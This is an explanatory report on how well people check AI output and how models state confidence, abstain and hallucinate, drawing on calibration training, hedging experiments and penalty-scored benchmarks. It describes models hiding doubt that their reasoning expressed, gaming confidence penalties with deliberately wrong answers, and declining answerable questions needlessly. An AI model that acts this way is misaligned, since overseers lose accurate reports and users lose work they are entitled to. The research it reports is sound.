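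The evidence that the better AI led to worse decisions is weak. The one-point difference in right decisions could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.5). Dell'Acqua also scored decisions on a ten-point scale that took the recruiters' confidence into account. On that scale, the group with the weaker AI scored about 0.2 points higher, a borderline statistically significant result (p between 0.05 and 0.06).

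The averages give a rough idea of what the recruiters changed. Those with the 85% AI went against it on about 26 of every 100 applications and made 74 right decisions, so they must have corrected about 8 of its 15 errors and overridden about 18 of its right answers. The same calculation for the 75% AI gives about 24 of its 25 errors corrected and 23 right answers overridden. The figure of 24 out of 25 is too high to take literally, but the recruiters apparently did catch a larger share of the weaker AI's errors, and they also overrode more of its right answers.

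Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the better AI would have been right 85% of the time on its own, so involving recruiters lowered its accuracy by about 11 points. Collins also notes that the instructions described the two systems with different words as well as different numbers, saying one had been performing "very well" and the other "well", so it isn't clear what the recruiters were reacting to. Collins expects the difference in time and effort to replicate better than the difference in accuracy.

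More recent experiments show that help from an AI doesn't necessarily make people better at finding its errors. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. One form of AI help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the AI got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, which was not statistically significant. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues redesigned the display for people checking an agent's work, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. These results suggest that a reviewer's confidence is a poor measure of the review's accuracy. They don't show that people check less carefully as AI improves, because neither experiment compared a weaker AI with a stronger one.

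### Fewer errors despite worse checking

Better AI can reduce total errors even if people check it less carefully. Suppose an AI answers 1,000 questions and gets 80% right, and a reviewer catches 60% of its errors without introducing new ones. Of the 200 errors, 80 remain. The table shows how far the reviewer's catch rate could fall as the AI improves without leaving more than 80 errors.

| AI's success rate | Errors before review | Catch rate that leaves 80 errors |
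|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 60% |
| 85% | 150 | 47% |
| 90% | 100 | 20% |
| 92% | 80 | 0% |

If the AI improves to 90% and the reviewer's catch rate halves to 30%, 70 errors remain. Oversight is much worse, but clients receive fewer errors than before. Above 92%, they would receive fewer errors even if the reviewer stopped checking. A small improvement is riskier. If the AI only reaches 85% and the catch rate falls to 30%, 105 errors remain, which is more than before the upgrade.

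Qi and Wang reach a similar conclusion with a mathematical model of workers who divide limited effort among many projects. A better AI always improves the combined result if workers judge its ability correctly. But when they overestimate it, they withdraw too much effort, and over some range a better AI makes the combined result worse.

The number of severe errors reaching clients can also rise while the total falls. Rabanser and colleagues found that violations have become much rarer overall, but severe ones still occur occasionally in the newest models. Suppose 10 of the original 200 errors were severe, such as a missed court deadline, and the improvement to 90% removed only minor ones. With the catch rate down from 60% to 30%, total errors reaching clients fall from 80 to 70, but severe ones rise from 4 to 7.

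## Expressed uncertainty that matches how often the AI is right

When an AI makes fewer errors, a reviewer has to search harder for each one, so knowing where the errors probably are helps more. An AI can help the reviewer find them by stating how confident it is in each answer. Researchers score stated confidence in three main ways, and a system can do well on one and badly on another.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

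The usual measure of *calibration* sorts answers into groups with similar confidence and averages the gaps between that confidence and the share of answers that are right:

Expected calibration error = sum over groups of (group's share of all answers) × |share right in the group − average confidence in the group|

The usual measure of *discrimination*, AUROC, looks at every pair made up of one right answer and one wrong answer:

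AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence + half of the tied pairs) / all pairs

AUROC is 1 if every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 if ranking answers by confidence is no better than ranking them at random.

The *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, reflects both. If q is the confidence stated in an answer, and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

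Brier score = average of (q − z)²

Lower scores are better. In the table below, every system answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Systems A and B are the ones a reviewer chose between earlier. A reports the same confidence for every answer, while B marks 30 answers as doubtful, including 18 of its 20 errors.

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% for every answer | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
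| 80% for every answer (System A) | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 40% for the doubtful answers, 97% for the rest (System B) | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| 90% for the doubtful answers, 99% for the rest (an overconfident B) | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.17 |

The overconfident B has a slightly worse Brier score than A, but it is far more useful to a reviewer with time for only 30 checks because it ranks its answers as well as the original B does. However, a reviewer who checks every answer below 75% confidence would mistakenly check none, because the overconfident B never reports confidence that low. Reviewers can use discrimination to decide which answers to check first, while calibration helps them decide when to stop.

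Poor calibration is also easier to repair than confidence that doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. B is overconfident, but anyone with a record of its past answers can see that the ones it labels "90%" are right about 40% of the time, and can correct the label. Relabelling can't make A's confidence useful for choosing what to check, because A gives every answer the same number.

### Internal confidence and stated confidence

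Language models write text in small pieces called tokens and compute a probability for each possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, a developer can read the probability the model gave to an answer such as "C". On an open question, the developer can ask the model whether its own answer is true and read the probability of "true". These probabilities are the model's internal confidence, which readers don't normally see. They can differ widely from the model's stated confidence, which is a number or a phrase such as "I'm fairly sure" that the model writes as part of its text.

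Without special training, models tend to state high confidence whether their answers are right or wrong. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled answers to mathematics questions from three small open models. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 50%, and the confidence given for wrong answers also clustered at a few high values. Larger models can do better. In *Rethinking LLM Verification*, Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5 to judge possible answers to medical questions and report its confidence. The calibration error was only 0.085, but the AUROC was 0.69, which means that in about three out of ten pairs of one right and one wrong judgment, the wrong one had the higher confidence.

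### Training a model to state honest confidence

Developers use reinforcement learning to train models to reason. The model attempts many questions, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring output more likely. The standard score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess therefore scores as high as a well-founded answer, and the model does no worse by stating an error confidently than by admitting doubt.

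Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence after each answer and subtracted a Brier penalty from the score:

Reward = z − (q − z)²

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. The average reward depends on the confidence the model states:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
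| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

Honesty pays best here, and the same holds for any probability. If h is the chance that the answer is right, the average reward simplifies to:

Average reward = h² − (q − h)²

The second term is zero only when the stated confidence equals h. The model then receives h², which is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so picking its best answer also increases its reward.

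Both parts of the reward are necessary. If the reward were only the Brier penalty, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Under the combined reward, that answer earns 0, while an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right earns an average of 0.36. Some other penalties would make the deliberate error score higher than the honest answer. With a logarithmic penalty, for example, the honest answer would earn an average of 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07, while the deliberate error would still earn 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the method works with penalties that have a suitable upper limit, which the logarithmic penalty lacks.

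They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason for doubt. Standard training produced 63.0% accuracy, a calibration error of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. Training with the new reward produced 62.1%, 0.03 and 0.69. Stated confidence went from useless to moderately informative, while accuracy fell by about one point.

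The gains were smaller on unfamiliar material. Across six other sets of questions, the calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after standard training and 0.40 before training. The model was also sometimes highly confident in several contradictory answers to the same question. On mathematics, a second model trained only to predict whether the first was right had better discrimination (0.78 against 0.67), but this requires running two models.

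Training with the new reward reduced calibration error much more than instructions did. When the researchers told the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward had an error of 0.09, even without writing such an analysis.

The proof concerns the best possible outcome, which training may not reach, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the reward as an incentive for calibration, not a guarantee. Several successors try to bring training closer to that outcome.

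Learning to state lower confidence may interfere with learning to answer. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained a newer model, Qwen3-8B, and tested it on a 2024 mathematics competition. Accuracy was 40.0% with the standard reward and 32.8% with the combined one. When they scored the answer and the confidence separately, so that each score affected only its own part of the text, accuracy was 41.6%. However, the competition has only 30 problems, and across all five of their mathematics tests the combined reward lowered accuracy by less than one point. Wang and colleagues, who used the same model, found slightly higher accuracy with the combined reward than with the standard one.

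Another weakness of the combined reward is that an answer given with 0% confidence earns nothing, whether it is right or wrong. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) proposes a reward that always leaves a gap between right and wrong answers. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses confidence that the model expresses during its reasoning.

Wang and colleagues identify a problem that affects discrimination. A model can learn only from the confidence levels it tries, and one that almost always gives 90% or more rarely tries 30%, even when 30% would earn a better reward. When they trained Qwen3-8B with the combined reward, calibration improved but discrimination did not. The model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

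Their remedy is to train first on examples that cover the whole range of confidence. They sampled 50 answers to each question and set each answer's target confidence halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and its own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). They then trained with the combined reward. Across eight sets of mathematics questions, this preparation lowered the calibration error from 0.14 to 0.09 and raised AUROC from 0.82 to 0.86. Across eight sets of general questions, which were unlike the training material, the calibration error fell from 0.31 to 0.18, but AUROC rose only from 0.69 to 0.71. Even without the preparation, the combined reward had raised AUROC on mathematics from the original model's 0.72 to 0.82, which is better than the training curves suggest.

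These methods need a program that can check whether an answer is right, which is possible for mathematics and factual questions but much harder for a legal memo. The experiments also used small models. The results show that training can make stated confidence match accuracy much more closely on familiar kinds of question, but that it is harder to improve how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones on unfamiliar kinds.

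### How people read uncertainty

A well-trained confidence signal helps a reviewer only if the reviewer interprets it correctly. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well ordinary text conveys a model's internal confidence to readers. In their first experiment, 122 Americans each saw 40 questions with an AI's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are now old models.

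The models' internal confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The participants' estimates scored 0.59 to 0.60, barely better than guessing. Participants also generally thought the AI was right more often than it was. Some of that overestimation may come from the choice of questions. Because the questions covered all levels of internal confidence, they were harder than usual, and the AI got only 50–63% of them right. That can't explain why participants were worse than the models at separating right from wrong answers, because both faced the same questions.

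In a second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers told the models to sound unsure, somewhat sure or sure, and varied the length of the explanations. People's confidence closely followed the wording. It also rose with length, although longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the AI gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure", a difference that could easily be chance.

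The researchers then kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This simulates a system whose wording matches its confidence, but no participant used such a system. The participants' own answers also didn't become more accurate. Most participants lacked the knowledge to improve on the AI, so knowing that an answer was doubtful didn't help them find a better one. When they changed an answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI had been right on 39% of the same questions.

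Phrases also convey confidence imprecisely. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers with different openings. They relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 92% of those that began "I'm completely sure it's". But the figures for "I'm pretty sure it's" and "I'm pretty confident it's" were 52% and 84%, though the two phrases mean nearly the same thing. A developer who wants a phrase to convey 70% confidence would have to test it on readers, whereas a number needs less interpretation.

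An influential early experiment found that hedging can reduce overreliance on AI. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Some participants worked without AI, and the rest saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. The search engine never hedged for one group. For two other groups, it opened half its answers with a hedge, which was either first-person, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", or impersonal, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems". First-person hedges made people agree with the AI less often and answer more accurately, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Microsoft's design guidance page *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* recommends first-person hedges based on this study but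 warns that such measures can backfire.

The hedges in that experiment appeared at random, so they were no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. They probably helped because the AI was wrong so often that almost any reason to distrust it was useful, and because participants could look things up elsewhere. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, the same hedges would mostly have cast doubt on right answers.

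### What happens when the doubt is in the wrong place

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, traced an AI's uncertainty from the model to a human partner. Their data came from a puzzle in which a person sees a target pattern and an AI sees 24 similar-looking pieces. The person describes each piece ("the pink spiral"), and the AI picks one and places it, but the person can't see which one it picked.

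In 554 placements, GPT-4.1 chose the right piece 53% of the time, but its raw token probabilities averaged 0.97, a calibration error of 0.44. The researchers then applied a single correction that spreads the probabilities more evenly over the pieces. This lowered average confidence to 0.53 and calibration error to 0.16, but it also lowered AUROC from 0.64 to 0.62. Asking the model how likely each piece was to be right worked about as well, with a calibration error of 0.15 and an AUROC of 0.65.

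Even that last method had a Brier score of 0.253. Stating 53% for every placement would have scored 0.249, so the model's confidence levels were no better as probabilities than System A's.

The model's uncertainty responded to some causes of error but not others. It rose when the researchers made the instructions vaguer. When they added look-alike pieces, uncertainty hardly changed, even though errors rose from 19% to 50%. The model often moved its confidence to one wrong piece instead of dividing it among the similar ones.

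The researchers then showed recorded moves to 210 people in the UK, who took the human partner's role. Participants decided whether to accept each move or question it by undoing it, asking for an explanation or giving a clearer instruction. Each person saw one of five versions. Only 36% of the recorded moves were right.

| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
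| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The same, plus a precise description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| The description, plus hedges on about half of the wrong moves and no right ones | 74% | 36% |
| The description, plus hedges where the AI's own uncertainty was high | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the AI's board | 65% | 30% |

With the original messages, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. Adding perfectly placed hedges worked about as well as letting people see the board. But placing the hedges required knowing the right answers, which no system in use would have.

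Hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty did much worse. They appeared on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones, so 69% of the hedged moves were wrong, compared with 64% of all moves. Acceptance of the hedged right moves fell from 87% to 49%. For every 100 moves, these hedges led people to accept about 4 fewer wrong moves and question about 7 more right ones than the description alone did. If the AI had been right 80% of the time and people had reacted the same way, they would have accepted about one fewer wrong move and questioned 15 more right ones.

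The differences between this version and the description alone were not statistically significant, and participants judged recordings instead of working with a live partner. The AI's uncertainty was uninformative on these moves, with an AUROC of 0.5, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to a moderately good signal. It does show that people act on hedges without being able to tell whether they are well placed.

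### The objection that an AI could hedge on everything

An AI that says "I may be wrong about this" with every answer is never overconfident, and one that always says "80%" is perfectly calibrated if 80% of its answers are right. Neither helps a reviewer choose which answers to check. Developers who aim only for better calibration could end up with such systems, and training sometimes moves in that direction. When Wang and colleagues used their preliminary training without the reward that normally follows it, calibration error on general questions fell from 0.47 to 0.25. But AUROC, which measures discrimination (how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones), also fell, from 0.66 to 0.61. Rabanser and colleagues similarly found that some of the newest agents had improved in calibration but not in discrimination.

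The objection is right about calibration alone, but not about expressed uncertainty in general. A company can still use a constant 80% to judge whether an AI is good enough for a job. But a person checking individual answers needs the AI to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Developers who want to help reviewers should therefore report AUROC, which measures this, alongside calibration error, and test it on the kind of work the reviewers do.

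A statement of doubt can also help by identifying what is in doubt. If the AI says "I'm 60% sure the deadline is 14 March", the law office's paralegal has to recheck the whole contract. The paralegal would only need to find out whether Good Friday counts as a business day if the AI said "The deadline is 14 March if Good Friday counts as a business day, which the contract doesn't say". Even with the same confidence, the second version takes much less effort to check.

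The puzzle study offers some support for this. The precise description contained no expression of doubt, but people could compare it with the instruction, and they accepted far fewer wrong moves without rejecting more right ones. When the newer GPT-5 asked for clarification, it almost always named the pieces it might be confusing. Working from images, it asked on 22% of the turns where the original AI had been wrong and 11% of those where it had been right. Working from written descriptions of the pieces, it asked about equally often in both cases.

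Steyvers and colleagues provide some contrary evidence. The long explanations in their study often included reasons for doubt, yet people still couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones. But the researchers had told the models how sure to sound, regardless of the models' internal confidence, so the models had to invent some of those reasons. Invented reasons lengthen an explanation without giving a reviewer anything useful to check. For example, when asked to sound unsure about two carts that collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they have the same velocity, then added that they might be moving in different directions.

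## Saying "I don't know" and reporting failure

An AI that is unsure of an answer can give it with a warning that it may be wrong, or can withhold the answer, which is called *abstention*. The warning prevents an error only if a reader acts on the warning. Abstention prevents the error even when nobody reviews the work, but the AI may withhold a correct answer.

### What counts as abstention

Suppose a lawyer asks an assistant for the deadline to appeal a judgment. "I can't tell from these documents" is abstention. "It's probably 14 March" is a hedge, since it still gives a date that the lawyer might use. "Which court gave the judgment?" is a request for clarification, and the assistant can answer once it has the missing fact. "I don't give legal advice" is a refusal on policy grounds, and it doesn't show whether the assistant knows the date. Ravikumar (2026) argues in *The Missing "I Don't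 Know"* that developers should score such refusals separately, because including them would distort a measure of capability.

Researchers define abstention differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) counts any response that avoids a definitive answer as abstention, including caveats and clarifying questions. One of its examples asks for a dog's drug dose at 5 mg per kilogram but omits the dog's weight. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) sorts answers to factual questions into right, partly right, wrong and "not attempted". The last group includes a response in which the model says it doesn't know and then names two candidates, one of them correct.

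### Fewer answers and fewer errors

An AI that abstains more answers a smaller share of questions, but its error rate on the rest should be lower. How much lower depends on discrimination. System B from the earlier sections can abstain on the 30 answers it marks as doubtful, which include 18 of its 20 errors. System A is equally confident in every answer, so it can only choose at random which ones to withhold.

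| | Answered | Right | Wrong | Errors among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either system, answering everything | 100 | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| B, abstaining on its 30 doubtful answers | 70 | 68 | 2 | 3% |
| A, abstaining on 30 answers at random | 70 | 56 | 14 | 20% |

B gives up 12 right answers to avoid 18 wrong ones. A gives up 24 right answers to avoid 6 wrong ones, and its remaining answers are no more trustworthy than before.

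Whether B withholds its doubtful answers or only marks them matters less when there is a reviewer, because a reviewer who redoes those 30 questions ends up with the same two errors either way. Marked answers may save the reviewer some work, but they may also mislead, as happened to the radiologists whose diagnoses got worse when they saw an AI's uncertain prediction.

How cautious an AI should be depends on what happens to the questions it declines. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. If nobody else answers the declined questions, abstaining earns 0, so the AI should answer whenever it has more than a 50% chance of being right. If a person who is always right answers them, and we subtract 0.5 for that person's effort, abstaining earns 0.5, so the AI should answer only when its chance is above 75%. The same model should therefore abstain more often when a competent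 person is available.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Language models often guess when they should abstain. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech trace this to two stages of model development. They use "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence.

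In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this produces falsehoods even if every sentence in the training text is true. Imagine a collection of statements, half of them valid and half random errors. You sort them by the probability the model gives each one, and call everything above a certain cut-off valid. Then:

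Share of errors in what the model writes ≥ 2 × share of statements sorted wrongly − two corrections

Both corrections are usually small. One is the ratio of valid responses to possible errors, which for a birthday is 1 to 364. The other is the difference between the model's total probability above the cut-off and that of the training text, which pretraining pushes towards zero. So a model that can't recognise a false birthday will also write false birthdays. For facts that follow no pattern, the proof shows that the error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of all birthdays wrong.

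A model that always said "I don't know" would make no errors. This is consistent with the proof, because such a model would match its training text poorly and the second correction would be large. Vempala, a co-author of the paper, makes the same point in the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate* and adds that later training could in principle reduce the error rate to zero.

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess instead of saying "I don't know" because of how developers test them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, so guessing scores higher on average than abstaining, however small the chance of being right. A model that picks a birthday at random, for example, has a 1 in 365 chance of a point. Developers use these scores to choose their data, training methods and models, so they end up selecting for guessing.

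The remedy is to subtract a penalty, L, for each wrong answer:

Average score from answering = h − (1 − h) × L

This is above zero when h is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen threshold t, the tester therefore sets:

L = t / (1 − t)

| Answer only if the chance of being right is above | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
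| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99 |

Giving a share t of a point for abstaining, with no penalty for errors, creates the same incentive. Exams for people have long used such rules. Kalai and colleagues add that the tester should state the rule in the question, which they call an "open rubric". The right amount of caution depends on the stakes, since a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. If the penalty isn't stated, a model can't match its caution to the stakes the tester has in mind, so a cautious model does worse on tests without a penalty and one that guesses freely does worse on tests with a large penalty. If the tester states the rule, a single model can do well on both, and the tester can see whether it abstains more as the penalty rises.

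They also want developers to change the main tests instead of adding more specialised ones. They reviewed ten influential tests drawn from four leaderboards in mid-2025, and nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The exception was WildBench, which uses AI models to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale, but "I don't know" could earn 3 or 4 points there while a fair reply containing factual errors earned 5 or 6. SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, gives zero to both a faulty repair and an admission of uncertainty. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, has a separate calibration score, but a model that answered every question wrongly with 0% confidence would get a perfect calibration score.

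### What happened with four models

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether the scoring rule would change a developer's decision. They used the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA test and a simple safeguard in which a model answers twice, judges whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table shows the results when the questions included no information about scoring. The shares of wrong answers follow from the paper's scores with and without a penalty.

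| | Right, without and with the safeguard | Wrong, without and with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% |

The safeguard removed between a third and two thirds of the errors, but it lowered accuracy for all four models. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject it for every model, but would adopt it for every model if the scoring included a penalty of 1.

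When the researchers added the scoring rule to each question, the safeguard raised the scores of all four models at every penalty they tried (0, 1, 3 and 9). Stating the rule also helped without the safeguard. With a penalty of 1, it raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. But without the safeguard, the models adjusted far too little to the higher penalties. With penalties of 3 and 9, every model scored below zero, so it would have scored higher by answering nothing.

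The result with no penalty is weaker evidence for the safeguard than it seems, because in that condition the researchers replaced the safeguard with a procedure in which the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained. The gain of one or two points therefore came from a second attempt, not from admitting doubt. A penalty favoured the safeguard even when the models didn't know about the penalty, so most of the case for the safeguard depends on the penalty itself. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a threshold, so a model that follows a stated rule well might still misjudge the stakes of an ordinary request.

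### A small loss in accuracy and a large fall in errors

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's small models on SimpleQA:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older o4-mini is slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini. If a right answer earns 1 point and an error loses L points, o4-mini scores 0.24 − 0.75L and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 0.22 − 0.26L. The two are equal when L = 0.02/0.49, or about 0.04, so the newer model is the better choice when a wrong answer does more than about 4% as much harm as a right answer does good.

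The model is still not a good choice for many purposes. It was wrong on 54% of the questions it answered, compared with 76% for o4-mini. If a wrong answer loses one point, the model scores −0.04 and o4-mini scores −0.51, both below the zero they would get for answering nothing.

This calculation assumes the models' behaviour stays fixed, but Kalai and colleagues found that it changes with the instructions. In their own run of the test, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. When they told it that only right answers counted and that it should guess if unsure, it declined 1.5% and got 21.8% right, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%. Its accuracy had been lower than o4-mini's because it declined so many questions, rather than because it had less knowledge.

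The same figures show that its caution was justified. When it was not told to guess, it was right on 43% of the questions it answered. Telling it to guess led it to answer about 62 more of every 100 questions, but it got only about 6 of those 62 right, assuming its other answers stayed the same.

### Current results when wrong answers lose points

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, created AA-Omniscience to penalise wrong answers. The original version has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software. Models answer from memory, without a web search, after reading that it is better to admit ignorance than to get the answer wrong. Partly right answers and abstentions earn nothing:

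Score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

When Jackson and colleagues introduced the test in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. GPT-5 and Grok 4 each answered 39% of the questions correctly, compared with Claude's 36%, but made too many errors to match its score. Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead by answering more questions correctly, though it was no more cautious. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, it gave a wrong answer, rather than declining to answer, on 88% of the questions it didn't get right.

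Scores are now far higher. The live results on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* put Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Easier questions don't explain the rise, because the October 2026 revision removed questions that had become too easy and lowered scores by an average of two points. The published figures also allow an estimate of how two of the leaders reached their scores:

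| | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | about 68% | about 22% | about 10% |

On 1,000 such questions, with nobody reviewing the answers, Gemini 4 Carbon would give about 50 wrong answers and Claude Fable 5.1 about 220. But Gemini would leave about 370 questions without a full answer, compared with 100 for Fable. Fable is the better choice if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good; otherwise Gemini is. With a penalty of 9 per wrong answer, which suits work that calls for 90% confidence, Gemini would score about 17 and Fable about −130, though both might abstain more if the prompt stated the penalty.

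The share of failures on which a model gives a wrong answer is easy to misread on its own, because a model can get a low share by declining nearly every question it can't answer, even if it can answer hardly any. In an earlier version of the live results, Artificial Analysis listed a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, as the best on this measure, at 1%.

General rankings of models have begun to include these penalties. In the latest version of its general index, Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and avoidance of wrong answers a weight of 5%. If the second part is 100% minus the share of failures that were wrong answers, Gemini 4 Carbon gains about two points over Claude Fable 5.1. If accuracy had the whole 15%, Fable would instead gain between one and two points over Gemini. The top two models in the index were one point apart at its launch, so differences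 of this size can decide the order. Artificial Analysis also has a separate index of how well models make decisions, which includes a version of Humanity's Last Exam that lets models decline to answer.

AA-Omniscience tests only factual recall, and a product with web search would find many of the answers. OpenAI's GPT-5 generated the questions, which could favour related models.

### Questions that have no answer

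A model can correctly identify what it doesn't remember and still fail to detect that a question has no answer. To test this, Kirichenko and colleagues combined more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets with answerable ones. Some of the unanswerable questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise, or ask about events too recent to be in the model's training data. Others depend on personal opinion, leave out necessary facts, or don't make clear what the person wants. The researchers made some of the mathematics and science questions by deleting the background information and keeping only the final question.

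They tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Most did well on questions with no known answer but struggled with the other kinds of questions, and larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Another AI model judged whether each response was an abstention, and its judgments matched people's labels 88% of the time.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Abstention was an average of 24% lower in two reasoning models than in the models they were built from. It fell even in mathematics and science, the focus of the training. Giving one of the models more room to reason raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed flat or fell. The models often invented information missing from the questions, and their written reasoning sometimes expressed doubt that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable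 Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but often answer the unsolvable ones anyway.

This fits the explanation that Kalai and colleagues give. Training for reasoning usually rewards a match with a known answer, and every question in the training set has one, so a model is never rewarded for saying that a question can't be answered. Kirichenko and colleagues tested a series of models released at each stage of training, and found that abstention fell at the stage that used such rewards. However, two pairs of models is a small sample, and all the models they tested are now old. Ravikumar says that later training for honesty has narrowed the gap in the models people use, so the 24% is better evidence about a type of training than about current products.

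### When abstention is needless

An AI can score perfectly on unanswerable questions by declining everything, so Kirichenko and colleagues used two measures. *Recall* is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains, and *precision* is the share of its abstentions that were appropriate. If 20 of 100 questions have no answer and a model declines all 100, its recall is 100% and its precision is 20%. The models they tested generally had high precision, so far more of their errors came from answering unanswerable questions than from declining answerable ones. Telling the models when to abstain raised recall with little loss of precision.

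AA-Omniscience does less to discourage needless abstention. At launch, a model that declined every question would have scored zero and placed fourth out of 36. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that cutting the penalty from a full point to half a point would reduce the problem. Even the model that declined most often still attempted 42% of the questions, and the weakness matters less now that the leading models score around 50.

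When an AI withholds a correct answer, a person has to redo the work, or in an unattended system the work goes undone. In the four-model study, the safeguard made Gemini 3 Pro give 10 fewer right answers and 19 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions, so it was worthwhile only if a wrong answer did more than about half as much harm as a right answer did good. For GPT-5, which gave 7 fewer right answers and 30 fewer wrong ones, that threshold was less than half as high. This comparison doesn't address whether customers will tolerate an AI that often declines to answer.

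Because the right balance depends on the work, a single score can't show which model to use. Ravikumar proposes that testers report right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. A buyer could then apply any penalty, as in the comparison of Gemini and Fable. This works well for questions with one short answer, but Ravikumar doesn't say how to score longer or interactive work, where an abstention can still contain something useful. For example, "The contract allows 30 days but doesn't specify when they start" leaves a lawyer much less to do than "I don't know".

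### Agents that report failure

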